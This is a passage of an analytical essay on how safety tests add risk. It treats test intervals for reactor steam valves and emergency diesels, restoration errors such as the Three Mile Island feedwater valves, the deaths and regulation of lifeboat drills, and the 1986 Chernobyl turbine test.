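The second half is the test-caused risk, which has four parts. A test can trip the reactor (set off an emergency shutdown), wear out the equipment, leave a valve or switch in the wrong position, or keep the equipment out of service until the test is over. The group also mentions radiation doses to staff and the burden of work, which core damage frequency doesn't measure.

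Kim and colleagues call a test "risk-effective" when the detected risk, $R_D$, exceeds the caused risk. The label is easy to misread, because $R_D$ is also the risk that the plant runs while it waits for the next test. A plant could make any test "risk-effective" by waiting so long between tests that hidden failures accumulated. A test that doesn't meet the criterion may still be far better than no test, and usually the plant is just doing it too often.

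Their main example is testing the main steam isolation valves in a boiling water reactor, where steam flows straight from the reactor to the turbine. In an accident, these valves must shut within about three to five seconds to keep radioactive coolant inside the containment. But if one shuts by mistake at full power, the reactor trips and other systems have to carry away its heat.

To estimate how much risk such trips add, the group reviewed the 1985 records of 30 boiling water reactors and found nine shutdowns of the relevant kind, three of them caused by tests of these valves. The risk assessment for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania put the risk from all such shutdowns at 0.542 core damage accidents per million years of operation. The tests' one-third share of that is 0.181. The test-detected risk, with a test every 91 days, was 0.518.

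Detected risk grows in proportion to $T$. Trip risk shrinks as $1/T$, provided that every test has the same chance of causing a trip. The two figures for 91 days are therefore enough to calculate the rest (rounded, in core damage accidents per million years):

| Days between tests | Detected risk | Trip risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.08 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 54 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
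| 91 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.96 |

The two risks are equal at 54 days, and for curves of this shape the total risk is also lowest there. (*Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, an earlier paper by Kim, Martorell and colleagues from the same project, gives 50 days, but the published figures for 91 days give 54.) At least one plant in the records, Quad Cities 2 in Illinois, was testing its valves every two weeks. By these figures, that carried nearly twice the risk of quarterly testing, and about as much as testing every seven months.

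### How firm is the 54 days?

The estimate is based on three trips. With a count that small, the 95 per cent range for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8 trips, so the best test interval could be anywhere from 24 to 92 days. Kim and colleagues say that more data are needed.

The comparison between fortnightly and quarterly tests has a second problem. The Peach Bottom model assumes 0.8 shutdowns of this kind per reactor per year, whereas the 1985 records contain nine in 30 reactor-years, or 0.3. The higher figure implies that 6.7 per cent of valve tests trip the reactor. But thirty plants testing quarterly would carry out 120 tests a year, and three trips in 120 tests is 2.5 per cent. With the lower figure, the best interval falls to about 33 days, and fortnightly testing becomes less risky than quarterly testing, with a total risk of 0.52 per million years against 0.59. Since some plants tested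 more often than quarterly, the true chance of a trip per test was probably lower still. The study shows convincingly that valves can be tested too often, but not that fortnightly testing was too frequent.

The details of the three trips complicate the count further. At Quad Cities, a valve that should have closed by only a tenth closed completely because a limit switch had failed. At Hatch 2 in Georgia, a valve missed its time limit, so staff cycled it repeatedly to see whether it would speed up, until it drifted far enough shut to trip the reactor. At Brunswick 2 in North Carolina, one of the two solenoids holding a valve open had failed at some unknown earlier time. When the test switched off the other, the valve slammed shut. That test did harm by tripping the reactor, but it also revealed the failed solenoid.

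Frequent testing can still do little damage. The same 30 reactors ran roughly weekly tests of the system that protects the turbine from overspeeding. These tests caused six trips, but in *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues put the added risk at 0.037 per million years, a fifth of the figure for the valves. Each turbine test was about 40 times less likely to cause a trip than a valve test, and the trips left the normal cooling route available at first. It remains unknown whether weekly testing was too frequent, because the risk model left out the turbine control valves and so gave no estimate of the detected risk to compare with the risk from the trips.

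The assumption that the chance of a trip is constant is most doubtful for long intervals, because people who do a test once a year forget how and make more mistakes. The group therefore advises against using such curves to justify much more than doubling an interval. It calls the step from 91 to 150 days a marginal increase in risk. The increase is 38 per cent, although the extra 0.27 accidents per million years is small in absolute terms.

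### How tests wear out a diesel

The main concern with testing emergency diesel generators is wear rather than reactor trips, since a diesel can fail a test without disturbing the reactor. An emergency start takes a large engine from standstill to full load very quickly, and a diesel tested monthly does this at least 12 times a year. Gustafson and Kotowski, in *Maintenance concepts for Emergency Diesel Generator sets in nuclear power plants*, blame a regimen of fast starts, rapid loading, short runs and long idle periods for many of the problems that appear as these engines age.

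Kim and colleagues separate the stress of running from the stress of waiting. The two can combine, as when corrosion weakens an idle engine's connecting rod and the next run snaps it. Their model starts with a freshly overhauled diesel that has a chance $\rho_0$ of failing when someone tries to use it, plus a rate $\lambda_0$ of breaking while idle. Every test then raises both by a fixed share of their original values. After $n$ tests they are

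$$\rho(n) = \rho_0(1 + w_1 n), \qquad \lambda(n) = \lambda_0(1 + w_2 n)$$

From earlier diesel studies the group took $\rho_0$ = 0.02 and $\lambda_0$ = 0.00002 per hour, and derived $w_1$ = 0.0039 and $w_2$ = 0.0055. A hundred tests would thus raise the chance of failing on demand by 39 per cent and the idle failure rate by 55 per cent. The average unavailability after $n$ tests is

$$U_n = \rho_0(1 + w_1 n) + \frac{\lambda_0 T}{2}(1 + w_2 n)$$

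(The full model has another term for ageing that would happen without any tests. The diesel calculation sets it to zero.)

Wear contributes $n(\rho_0 w_1 + \lambda_0 w_2 T/2)$ to $U_n$. The group compares this with $\lambda_0 T/2$, the contribution from failures hidden between tests of an unworn diesel. With monthly testing, wear becomes the larger contribution after 61 tests, about five years after the last overhaul. With quarterly testing, this takes 111 tests, or 28 years.

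This looks like a strong argument for testing quarterly, but the same equations give a different answer when they compare the two schedules at the same age. The table adds a schedule of one test every three days, which US rules once imposed on unreliable diesels. It shows the percentage of the time for which the diesel would not work:

| Years since overhaul | Every 3 days | Monthly | Quarterly |
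|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

Without an overhaul, monthly testing remains better than quarterly testing for about 23 years. After five years the monthly diesel is more worn, but the quarterly one spends about two and a half times as long broken without anyone knowing. Skipping the 62nd test would not undo the wear from the first 61. The group's results also favor monthly testing, since the total risk when quarterly testing stops being "risk-effective" is about three times the corresponding figure for monthly testing.

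The model probably overstates wear, too. The group had no direct measurement of the damage one test does, so they took an estimate of how quickly diesels deteriorate with age and attributed all of it to testing, two thirds through failures on demand and one third through failures while idle. If some of that deterioration would have happened without testing, each test does less damage than assumed in the table. That would make monthly tests look even better and weaken the case against testing every three days. On the group's own numbers, though, the three-day schedule becomes worse than the monthly one within about nine months, even without counting downtime during tests.

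### American rules for failing diesels

Diesel reliability matters far more to a plant's safety than the valve tests do. The NRC's *Item B-56*, an account of its long effort to improve diesels, estimates that raising a poor diesel's reliability from 93 to 97 per cent would prevent 17 core melts per million years at a boiling water reactor and 23 at a pressurised water reactor, the other main American type. The whole risk linked to quarterly valve tests was 0.70 per million years. Early operating reports suggested that diesels started only about 94 per cent of the time, against a goal of 99 per cent.

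The NRC guidance of 1977 responded to failures with more tests. A new plant's diesels had to pass 69 tests in a row, a run that a diesel with exactly 99 per cent reliability would achieve half the time. After that, the interval depended on the number of failures in the plant's last 100 valid tests:

| Failures in the last 100 tests | Longest interval allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31 days |
| 2 | 14 days |
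| 3 | 7 days |
| 4 or more | 3 days |

This schedule is sensible in principle, because a test is more useful when a defect is more likely, as the general decision rule implies, and frequent tests show sooner whether a repair has worked. But 100 tests are too few to tell a good diesel from a mediocre one. If each start is independent, a plant whose diesels exactly meet the 99 per cent goal has a 26 per cent chance of two or more failures in 100 tests, which would trigger extra testing it doesn't need. A plant whose diesels are 94 per cent reliable has about an 86 per cent chance of ending up on the three-day schedule.

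Extra tests also do little to prevent the most common kind of failure, failure on demand. In the Brookhaven model, testing a diesel every three days instead of monthly cuts the average chance that it has failed unnoticed while idle from 0.73 to 0.07 per cent. The 2 per cent chance of failing on demand stays the same or rises with wear, and where the cause is a badly designed part, reducing it requires a better part.

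By 1983 the industry was complaining about how the diesels were tested as well as how often. NRC's *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983), a letter to all operators of reactors, defines fast cold starts as those with rapid acceleration and loading but no warm-up or prior oil circulation. The commission shared the concern but wanted evidence, so it asked each plant how many such starts its diesels had made in a year and whether they did harm. Seven months later, in *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), usually known as Generic Letter 84-15, it stated that cold fast starts cause "premature diesel engine degradation" and asked plants what they would do to reduce them.

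Several utilities agreed readily. Georgia Power (1984) wrote that it and its engine manufacturer had found that some of the required tests did not improve reliability. MP&L, the Mississippi utility that ran the Grand Gulf plant, wanted oil pumped through the engine before every planned start, except when demonstrating a cold fast start. The exception matters because a real blackout allows no time for preparation. A gentler start does the engine less harm but may miss a fault that appears only when the engine starts cold. Occasional cold starts limit this loss in detection probability.

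The next revision of the main diesel guide, in 1993, eliminated cold fast starts and reduced accelerated testing, according to an NRC summary. The NRC's letter *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (1994) then let plants drop the accelerated schedule. In exchange, plants had to run a maintenance programme in which they traced the root cause of each failure and weighed the benefit of preventing failures against the time a diesel spends out of service for maintenance. The letter's model rules kept the ordinary test every 31 days.

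By the 1993 revision, the NRC put diesel reliability across the industry at 98 per cent, up from 94. Fewer or gentler tests can't be credited with the whole improvement, because plants had also improved maintenance and procedures, and no one had assigned diesels at random to different schedules. The plants still on the accelerated schedule were there because their diesels had failed, so a simple comparison would make frequent testing look harmful even if it weren't. The record is consistent with gentler starts being better for the engines, but it doesn't support abandoning the monthly test.

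### Valves left shut after a test

A restoration error is a failure to put a safeguard back in working order after a test. It can happen without wear or an equipment fault if someone forgets a step. Kim and colleagues give the example of two isolation valves that normally stand open. If an operator closes both for a test and forgets to reopen them, that one lapse disables both, so the second valve gives no protection against the loss of the first.

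The best-known possible case is at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to Unit 2's steam generators, which draw heat from the reactor, stopped. The emergency feedwater pumps started, but no water got through because a valve was shut in each of the two lines leading from them. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier. An operator noticed and opened them about eight minutes into the accident.

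The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident could not establish why the emergency feedwater valves were closed. They may have stayed shut after the test, or someone may have reopened them and later closed them by mistake, possibly even in the first minutes of the accident. The commission judged that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, although discovering the closed valves distracted the operators at a bad moment. The core was damaged mainly because a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled about how much water the reactor held, cut back its emergency cooling. The accident therefore shows that both emergency lines can be shut without anyone noticing, but it is not an example of a test that caused a meltdown.

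Restoration errors call for a different remedy from wear or trips. Suppose each test has a chance $h$ of leaving the device disabled, and nobody notices until the next test. The device is then disabled for a fraction $h$ of the time, whatever the interval, because longer intervals make the errors rarer but make each one last longer. With $h$ = 0.003, the device in the first example would be unavailable 0.93 per cent of the time instead of 0.63, and its best interval would still be 26 days. Testing less often reduces this loss only if someone finds the error before the next test, say on a daily round. If that takes $m$ hours on average, the device is disabled for a fraction $hm/T$ of the time, which shrinks as the interval $T$ grows, but the daily round has already removed most of the harm.

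Having a second person check the valves after the test reduces $h$. Spacing out the tests of duplicate equipment also helps. If the chance of leaving one line shut is one in 1,000 and the two errors are independent, both lines will be shut after one test in a million. If the same tired operator handles both, and forgetting the first gives him a 50% chance of forgetting the second, the figure is one in 2,000. In its 1977 guidance, the NRC told plants to run routine tests on duplicate diesels at different times, and the model rules of 1994 also call for staggered tests.

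### Longer intervals and hidden ageing

Many American plants can now set most of their own test intervals by moving them from the plant's licence conditions into a programme that follows an NRC-approved method. The way each test is done stays fixed. To change an interval, engineers calculate the effect on the risk of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity, vary the uncertain assumptions, and compare the results with numerical limits. This is close to what the Brookhaven group proposed, but it uses the plant's own risk model and records instead of pooled data from 30 reactors. Guidance on diesels is also changing. In June 2026 the NRC published its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) on testing emergency power sources and asked for comments. The guide would replace a version from March 2007.

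The calculations are least reliable for equipment that nobody has ever left untested for so long. A failure rate estimated from monthly tests describes the first month of idleness, and using it for a whole year assumes that no new problem begins later. Kim and colleagues mention one such worry about the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. Operators tested them weekly by moving each at least one notch, and longer gaps might leave stagnant water around the seals, because the movement helps to flush it out. Engines also benefit from being run, if the run is long enough. The Minnesota Department of Health (2016) warns that short monthly test runs may harm an emergency generator's engine, and says that a run should be long enough to lubricate every part. In such cases the test is also maintenance, a benefit that neither the formula for the best interval nor the wear model includes.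 Crews need practice too, and at Fukushima in 2011 operators had to rely on a cooling system that they had never seen running.

Ageing also undermines the assumption of a constant $\lambda$. The diesel studies that the Brookhaven group used suggest that the idle failure rate rises by 0.000004 per hour for each year of service, so a rate of 0.00002 doubles in five years. If time causes that rise, the formula for the best interval gives shorter intervals as the diesel gets older, about 30 per cent shorter after five years. If testing causes it, the wear model favours testing less. Ordinary plant records seldom separate the two causes, because a diesel tested every month gains a month of age with every test. Engineers can separate them by comparing diesels of the same age with different numbers of starts, or by stripping engines down and looking for the marks of hard starting and of corrosion.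 Until a plant has such evidence, it is safer to lengthen intervals in small steps and inspect the equipment at each one.

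## Lifeboat drills: deaths in practice and lives saved at sea

In a traditional lifeboat drill, the crew sit inside the boat while it hangs over the ship's side, often more than 10 metres above the water, whereas engineers testing a diesel generator can stand clear of it. The drill tests the boat and its launching gear and gives the crew practice in using them. But these drills kill people somewhere in the world every few months, and some seafarers believe that lifeboats have killed more people than they have saved.

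### From the deck to the water and back

Most ships carry their lifeboats on davits, pairs of steel arms along the ship's side. The crew first undo the gripes, the lashings that hold the boat in place. The davits swing the boat out over the water, and a winch lets out two wires called falls, one at each end. The boat goes down under its own weight while a brake on the winch controls its speed. If people board on the way down, short wires called tricing pennants pull the boat against the ship. The crew should then rig ropes and pulleys called bowsing tackles, which take over from the pennants and let the boat swing out gently.

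A hook at each end connects the boat to a fall, the wire that lowers it. Once the boat is afloat, someone inside pulls a lever that opens both hooks. Ships built since 1 July 1986 must have hooks that can also open with weight on them, because waves may keep the falls tight after the boat reaches the water. *Development of Lifeboat Design* (Peachey and Pollard, 2006), a study for the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), found a dangerous flaw in many of these hooks. The boat's weight tends to push them open, and only the operating mechanism keeps them shut. A corroded cable or a single mistake by the crew can therefore drop the boat. If only one hook opens, the boat may hang vertically from the other or tear loose and fall.

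After the drill, the crew steer back under the falls, reconnect and reset the hooks, and ride up as the winch hoists the boat. A hook that they haven't fully reset may hold at first, then open at any time before the boat is next afloat. This is a restoration error, like leaving a reactor valve shut after a test, and it may harm the crew at the next drill or the passengers in a real emergency.

Most accidents happen during recovery, when the boat is hoisted back aboard, according to CHIRP's *Lifeboat Drills*, an article from a confidential reporting scheme for seafarers. One person died this way on the container ship *Nicolai Maersk* in Auckland in February 2001. According to TAIC's *container vessel Nicolai Maersk fatality during lifeboat drill*, the official New Zealand report, the winch motor kept cutting out while the crew tried to stow the boat. They closed an electrical contact by hand,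 which bypassed the safety switches, and the winch pulled the davit arms against their stops until both falls snapped. Crews abandoning a sinking ship don't hoist the lifeboat back aboard, so accidents of this kind come almost entirely from testing.

### What the accident records show

The best-known British figures come from the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), whose *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001) covers ten years of reports from merchant ships. Its categories add up to 125 incidents, in which 12 seafarers died and 87 were injured. (The injury figure is probably a little too high, because it includes seven davit injuries listed in a table, while the text reports none.) All these accidents happened in training or testing, with experienced seafarers doing or supervising the work.

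MAIB says the 12 deaths were 16 per cent of all lives lost on merchant ships, but that figure divides them by the 73 deaths from other causes. They were 14 per cent of all 85 deaths, and falls overboard and entering confined spaces each accounted for the same share. Six of the 12 died in one accident, when a hook opened too early. Two others died in a trial of experimental tricing and bowsing gear rather than in a routine drill.

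MAIB found "no balancing payoff in lives saved by these systems." In ten years it had received no report of anyone using a lifeboat in an evacuation. The nearest case was a ferry fire in which the crew prepared the lifeboats, but the master sent people through a side door into tugs and rescue boats from the shore. But MAIB knew that ships under other flags had used their lifeboats. Everyone aboard the cruise ship *Sun Vista* got away safely in calm weather in May 1999, although investigators found many faults in the boats. MAIB therefore did not claim that lifeboats kill more people than they save worldwide. It asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, to study whether ships still need them.

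InterManager, a trade association for companies that manage ships and crews, has since tried to count the accidents worldwide. Its secretary general, Szymanski, explains in *Why lifeboat safety must be taken seriously* that no central record existed, so the association collected cases from maritime records going back to 1980. In *Reducing lifeboat risks*, Szymanski reports 420 deaths, 346 serious injuries and 116 minor ones since 1981, or about ten deaths a year. IBJ's *Accidents on ships under scrutiny as InterManager submits statistics to IMO* (2024) reports that the data cover naval vessels, oil rigs, tugs and supply boats as well as merchant and cruise ships. By May 2024 InterManager had gathered 538 incidents, including 50 near misses, and only 19 per cent of them were available in IMO's database.

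Published death tolls vary. Using InterManager figures, Maritime Magazine's *Seafarer lives don't need to be risked during lifeboat drills* gives 419 deaths since 1981, and Lloyd's List's *Crew do not need to be on lifeboats during drills* gives 481. In late 2024 Szymanski wrote of "some 540 people" killed, which is so close to the 538 incidents that someone may have confused incidents with deaths. These are the latest dated figures, so the toll for 2025 and 2026 is unknown. IIMS's *Lifeboat Incidents*, an overview by a professional body for marine surveyors, gives 419 to 420 deaths for 1981 to 2023 and reports that over 98 per cent of incidents happen in drills, maintenance, inspections or training rather than in emergencies.

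### Do lifeboats kill more people than they save?

A reader of the shipping site gCaptain once suggested debunking the claim that lifeboat accidents have killed more people since the *Titanic* than lifeboats have saved. In *A Simple Way To Prevent Fatalities At Sea*, gCaptain says it does not know whether the claim is true. The blog Microkhan repeats a similar claim about drills and cites the MAIB review as credible evidence.

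The review can't settle the matter, because Britain had too few shipwrecks in those ten years. Roberts and Carter (2018), in *Causes and circumstances of maritime casualties and crew fatalities*, list every accident to a British merchant ship since 1970 that killed crew members. Only three fall between 1989 and 1999: a fire on a ship in port, an explosion on a tanker at a dock, and a tug that capsized at Milford Haven. None seems to have called for lowering lifeboats. The list also leaves out accidents in which nobody died, so an evacuation that saved everyone aboard would not appear in it.

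Twelve British lifeboat deaths in ten years is 1.2 a year. If lifeboats save 500 people from a sinking ship who would otherwise have drowned, that one rescue offsets about 417 years of deaths at that rate (500/1.2). The 500 people saved would also outnumber the 420 lifeboat deaths InterManager has counted worldwide since 1981.

Suppose that, on average, only one British ship a century needs such a rescue. Lifeboats would then save an average of five lives a year, four times as many as are lost in drills. But about nine in ten decades would pass without a rescue, and anyone who studied one of those decades would find deaths in drills and no lives saved by lifeboats. The same problem arises wherever rare, very large events dominate an average, as in losses from nuclear accidents.

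The calculation depends heavily on assuming that all 500 would have drowned. Without lifeboats, some would have escaped in inflatable liferafts, and helicopters or nearby ships would have reached others. MAIB argued that modern distress signals bring help so quickly that survivors no longer need a boat they can navigate to land. If only one in ten would have died without the boats, the rescue saved 50 lives. That still equals 42 years of British lifeboat deaths, but only about five years of lifeboat deaths worldwide.

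There seems to be no reliable total of lives saved by lifeboats, only individual cases. Steamship Mutual (2002), an insurer, cites a report in Lloyd's List about 14 seafarers who abandoned a sinking ship in a North Atlantic storm. They used a free-fall lifeboat, which slides off a ramp into the sea with everyone strapped in. The ship was moving so violently that they might not have escaped in a conventional boat. That one launch may have saved more people than lifeboats killed in the ten years MAIB covered. IIMS mentions three major evacuations of ships in Europe in which the lifeboats hurt nobody. But when a ship heels steeply, lowering boats from davits becomes dangerous or impossible, as it did on the *Costa Concordia* in 2012 and the *Sewol* in 2014.

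The number of ships lost gives a rough idea of how effective lifeboats must be to save more people than they kill. The University of Portsmouth (2024) counts 26 vessels of more than 100 gross tonnes lost in 2023, of which 13 sank. Assuming each carried 20 people, 520 people had to get off a lost ship that year. Lifeboats kill about ten people a year, so they would offset those deaths by saving ten of the 520, or about 2 per cent. Counting only the ships that sank raises this to 4 per cent. Lifeboats would have to be nearly useless to save so few, so the claim that they kill more people than they save is probably false.

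It was much further from the truth in the 1990s, when more than 200 ships a year were lost. At that rate, lifeboats would have saved as many lives as they took if they had saved one person in 400. Drills take place on a fixed schedule however few ships sink, so safer shipping reduces the number of lives lifeboats save much faster than the number of deaths they cause.

### What the drills themselves are worth

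Even if lifeboats save far more people than they kill, dangerous drills may not be worthwhile. A drill benefits only the people who survive because of it. Suppose the boats in the example would have saved 475 of the 500 people even if the crew had never held a drill. Drills then account for only 25 of the lives saved, which offsets 21 years of British lifeboat deaths instead of 417.

Drills find real defects. MAIB describes one in which a fitting on a gripe caught on a bolt just after the boat began to move, and someone on deck had to free it. In an emergency, a boat full of people might have been stuck, unable to go up or down. Because the fault appeared in a drill, changing the size of the fitting cured it. INTERTANKO/OCIMF/SIGTTO's *Lifeboat Incident Survey 2000* (2000), from three tanker and gas shipping bodies, likewise notes that the design faults it collected might not have come to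 light without regular exercises. UK P&I Club's *Getting to grips with lifeboats*, from another insurer, blames a lack of regular use for badly maintained boats and crews who don't know the emergency procedures.

Crews can also learn bad habits from drills. The bowsing tackles are heavy, and crews often leave them out because the tricing pennants alone can hold a nearly empty boat. MAIB warns that this shortcut can become normal practice. If the tackles are left out when the boat is full, the pennants may snap and the boat may swing out while people are climbing in. Masters also tend to choose good weather for drills, for sound reasons, so they learn little about how the boat and crew would cope in a storm. Nobody seems to have measured how many more people survive a shipwreck because their crew had practised.

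### Taking people out of the dangerous steps

Regulators have kept the drills but removed people from some of the riskiest parts. Regulation III/19.3.3.3 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires a ship to launch each lifeboat at least once every three months and the boat's assigned crew to manoeuvre it in the water, but it does not require them to be aboard during the launch.

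IIMS traces the main changes. Amendments to this chapter of SOLAS took effect on 1 July 2006, after regulators had become concerned about deaths and injuries in drills. Another amendment followed on 1 July 2008, letting ships either launch free-fall boats with only the operating crew aboard or use other equipment to lower them to the water empty. In 2009 IMO's safety committee agreed that crews should not have to be aboard any lifeboat during launching unless the master thinks it necessary. Some operators missed this change, and Maritime Magazine reports that their safety manuals still put people in the boat. *Maritime Safety Week 2022* (2022), by the seafarers' union RMT, goes further and calls for a rule that nobody should be aboard during lowering and that the crew should board just above the waterline.

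IMO's current advice is in its *Revised Guidelines on Safety During Abandon Ship Drills Using Lifeboats* (6 July 2026). If a drill will put people in the boat, the crew should first lower and recover it empty, then lower it with only the people needed to operate it. IMO gives lowering a full boat as an example of a step that may involve unnecessary risk.

For free-fall boats, SOLAS also permits simulated launches in some drills. The crew secure the boat to its ramp with restraining devices, climb in, fasten their belts, go over the release procedure without activating the release, and climb out. They test the release mechanism at another time. The tanker owners' association INTERTANKO and its co-sponsors had argued for this separation because a drill that activates the release risks an accidental launch with everyone aboard.

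The release test has its own hazard because the restraints must stop a heavy boat that has just begun to slide. DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a summary of IMO's May 2026 meeting, describes a new rule requiring the equipment to withstand this shock. The rule enters into force on 1 January 2028. It applies to new installations from 1 January 2031, according to the *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* from LISCR, the Liberian ship registry.

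Hooks needed a different remedy. Peachey and Pollard argued that better training and maintenance could not make an unstable hook safe, because tired people working in the cold and dark will sometimes make mistakes. They wanted owners to replace such hooks with designs that the boat's weight holds shut, and recommended that crews bypass the hooks with shackles during drills until then. CHIRP favours fall preventers, shock-absorbing straps that catch the boat if a hook opens.

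SOLAS regulation III/1.5, in force since 1 January 2013, required owners to replace or modify hooks that did not meet a stricter standard. The deadline was the first scheduled dry-docking after 1 July 2014, and no later than 1 July 2019. Further changes followed in January 2026. MCA's *Adoption of amendments to the Life-Saving Appliances (LSA) Code* lists new safeguards against accidental release and limits on lowering speed, and IMO's *January 2026 Supplement* (2026) adds danger signs at each hook to alert crews to how to reset it correctly.

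Each gentler method gives up part of the original test:

| Method | What it still checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the boat empty and board it at the water | Davits, winch, brake, falls and hooks under the boat's own weight; engine and steering | Boarding from the deck; the gear under a full load; the crew's work during the descent |
| Lower it with a minimum crew | All of the above, plus the crew's work during the descent | Boarding by a full complement; the gear under a full load |
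| Bypass the hooks with shackles | Davits, winch, brake and falls | Whether the hooks would hold the boat |
| Simulate a free-fall launch | Boarding, seats, belts and knowledge of the release procedure | The release mechanism, the drop and handling the boat afterwards |
| Test the free-fall release separately | The release mechanism under load | The drop and the crew's performance |

Lowering the boat empty is the best of these options. It tests most of the machinery, and if a hook opens, nobody is inside. It doesn't test the gear under a full load, but other tests partly fill that gap. Manufacturers test launching gear at 2.2 times its working load, and installers test it again at 1.1 times. Those tests also need care, as MAIB records two deaths when davits failed under test. A fall preventer is better than a shackle for the same reason, because the hook still carries the weight and a fault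 can be found without dropping anyone.

The crew's skills are harder to replace. MAIB warned that an empty boat may be difficult to control, and crew who always board at the waterline never practise operating the boat as it is lowered. Gentler drills also create new chances to leave the boat unready for an emergency. If the crew forget to remove a shackle, the boat may remain attached to the sinking ship, and a restraint left on a free-fall boat could stop it from launching. IMO's guidelines therefore end the simulated launch with the removal of every restraint.

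### Have the deaths fallen?

No published evidence clearly shows that the measures so far have made lifeboats safer. According to IBJ, InterManager told the IMO in 2024 that the number of injuries from accidents with rescue and survival craft had remained "fairly consistent" from year to year. Szymanski sees some improvement in safety but thinks the measures have had too little effect. In 2023, a container-ship safety group was still calling for a complete redesign of lifeboats because launching them kept injuring and sometimes killing seafarers (MarineLink, *Lifeboats Need to be Reinvented, Industry Group Says*).

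Drilling with empty boats can't prevent every accident. Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society, used machine learning to analyse InterManager's database and found that one accident in 13 happened while the boat was still stowed (The Maritime Executive, *LR & InterManager Share Insights Into the Causes of Lifeboat Accidents*, 2021). The falls, the ropes that lower the boat, can also snap whatever the condition of the hooks, and CHIRP counts seven deaths in three such accidents.

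A moderate improvement would be hard to see in any case. On average, about ten people die each year worldwide, and a single accident can kill six, so the annual figure varies widely by chance. InterManager's totals of 419, 481 and 540 differ too much for anyone to work out recent deaths by subtracting one from another. IMO could measure the effect of its rules if ships reported how many launches they made with and without people aboard, and how many deaths occurred in each.

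## The Chernobyl turbine test: when the worst outcome dominates

On 26 April 1986, a test of backup power at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed the reactor that engineers hoped to make safer. A lifeboat drill can kill the people in the boat, but it can't sink the ship. When a test can destroy what it is meant to protect, one very unlikely outcome may account for nearly all of its expected harm, and engineers can learn little from a run of successful tests about how likely that outcome is.

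### Bridging the gap until the diesels start

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so pumps must keep water flowing past it even if the plant loses outside electricity. Emergency diesels can power the pumps, but they need time to start. The designers of the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, wanted the plant's own turbine to power the pumps until the diesels were ready. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and its generator can run pumps as the turbine slows down.

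The design relied on this safeguard in an accident that combined a burst pipe with a total loss of power. Yet Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without a test of it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, reprints a Soviet commission's findings on the earlier attempts. In 1982 engineers tried the idea on Unit 3 and found that the generator could not supply suitable power for long enough. They tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985.

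The next trial was due on 25 April 1986, just before Unit 4 shut down for maintenance, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The test was to start with the reactor producing 700 megawatts (MW) of heat, a little over a fifth of full power. But the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked the plant to wait, and the reactor stayed at half power until late that evening. Soon after midnight, while the operators were lowering the power, it dropped to about 30 MW for reasons the commission could not establish. Xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, was holding back the chain reaction. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to counter it, but could raise the power only to 200 MW. They went ahead with the test at that level.

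### Which protections were off

At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the disaster on "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. Western nuclear professionals adopted this emphasis on human error while trying to reassure the public at home, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's advisers also accepted the Soviet account, but revised their view in 1992 after learning that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rules.

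| Protection | What the staff did | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Shut it off for about 11 hours, with the chief engineer's permission | None, in the advisers' view |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it, as procedures required at low power | Leaving it on might only have brought the destruction forward |
| Shutdown on low water in the steam drums | Left it at the lower of two settings, against the rules | None; it still worked at that setting |
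| Minimum reserve of control rods in the core | Let it fall to the equivalent of 8 rods, when the rules required a shutdown at 15 | Probably large |

In 1986 the advisers wrote that the automatic shutdown in the second row would have saved the reactor. By 1992 they thought that the shutdown that did take place had probably been decisive in destroying it. The blocked automatic shutdown would have inserted the same rods about half a minute earlier.

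### A shutdown system that sped up the reaction

The water in an RBMK absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Steam absorbs fewer, so in a core with partly used fuel, boiling speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. (With fresh fuel, boiling slows the reaction.) Other effects kept this feedback in check during normal operation, but not at low power with so few control rods in the core.

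The rods also had a fault. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the neutron-absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water filled the channel beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. A reserve of rods already partway into the core would have begun to slow the reaction at once, but the operators didn't know that emergency shutdown depended on it. They thought it was there to keep the power evenly spread. The equipment that calculated the reserve stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

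At 1:23:04 a.m. the operators cut off steam to the turbine. As the turbine slowed, it powered four of the eight main pumps for 36 seconds, and the Soviet commission found nothing in the records that required intervention. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nobody has established why. Three seconds later the alarms for excessive power went off. Calculations suggest that the power rose by a factor of several tens within about five seconds. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's cover.

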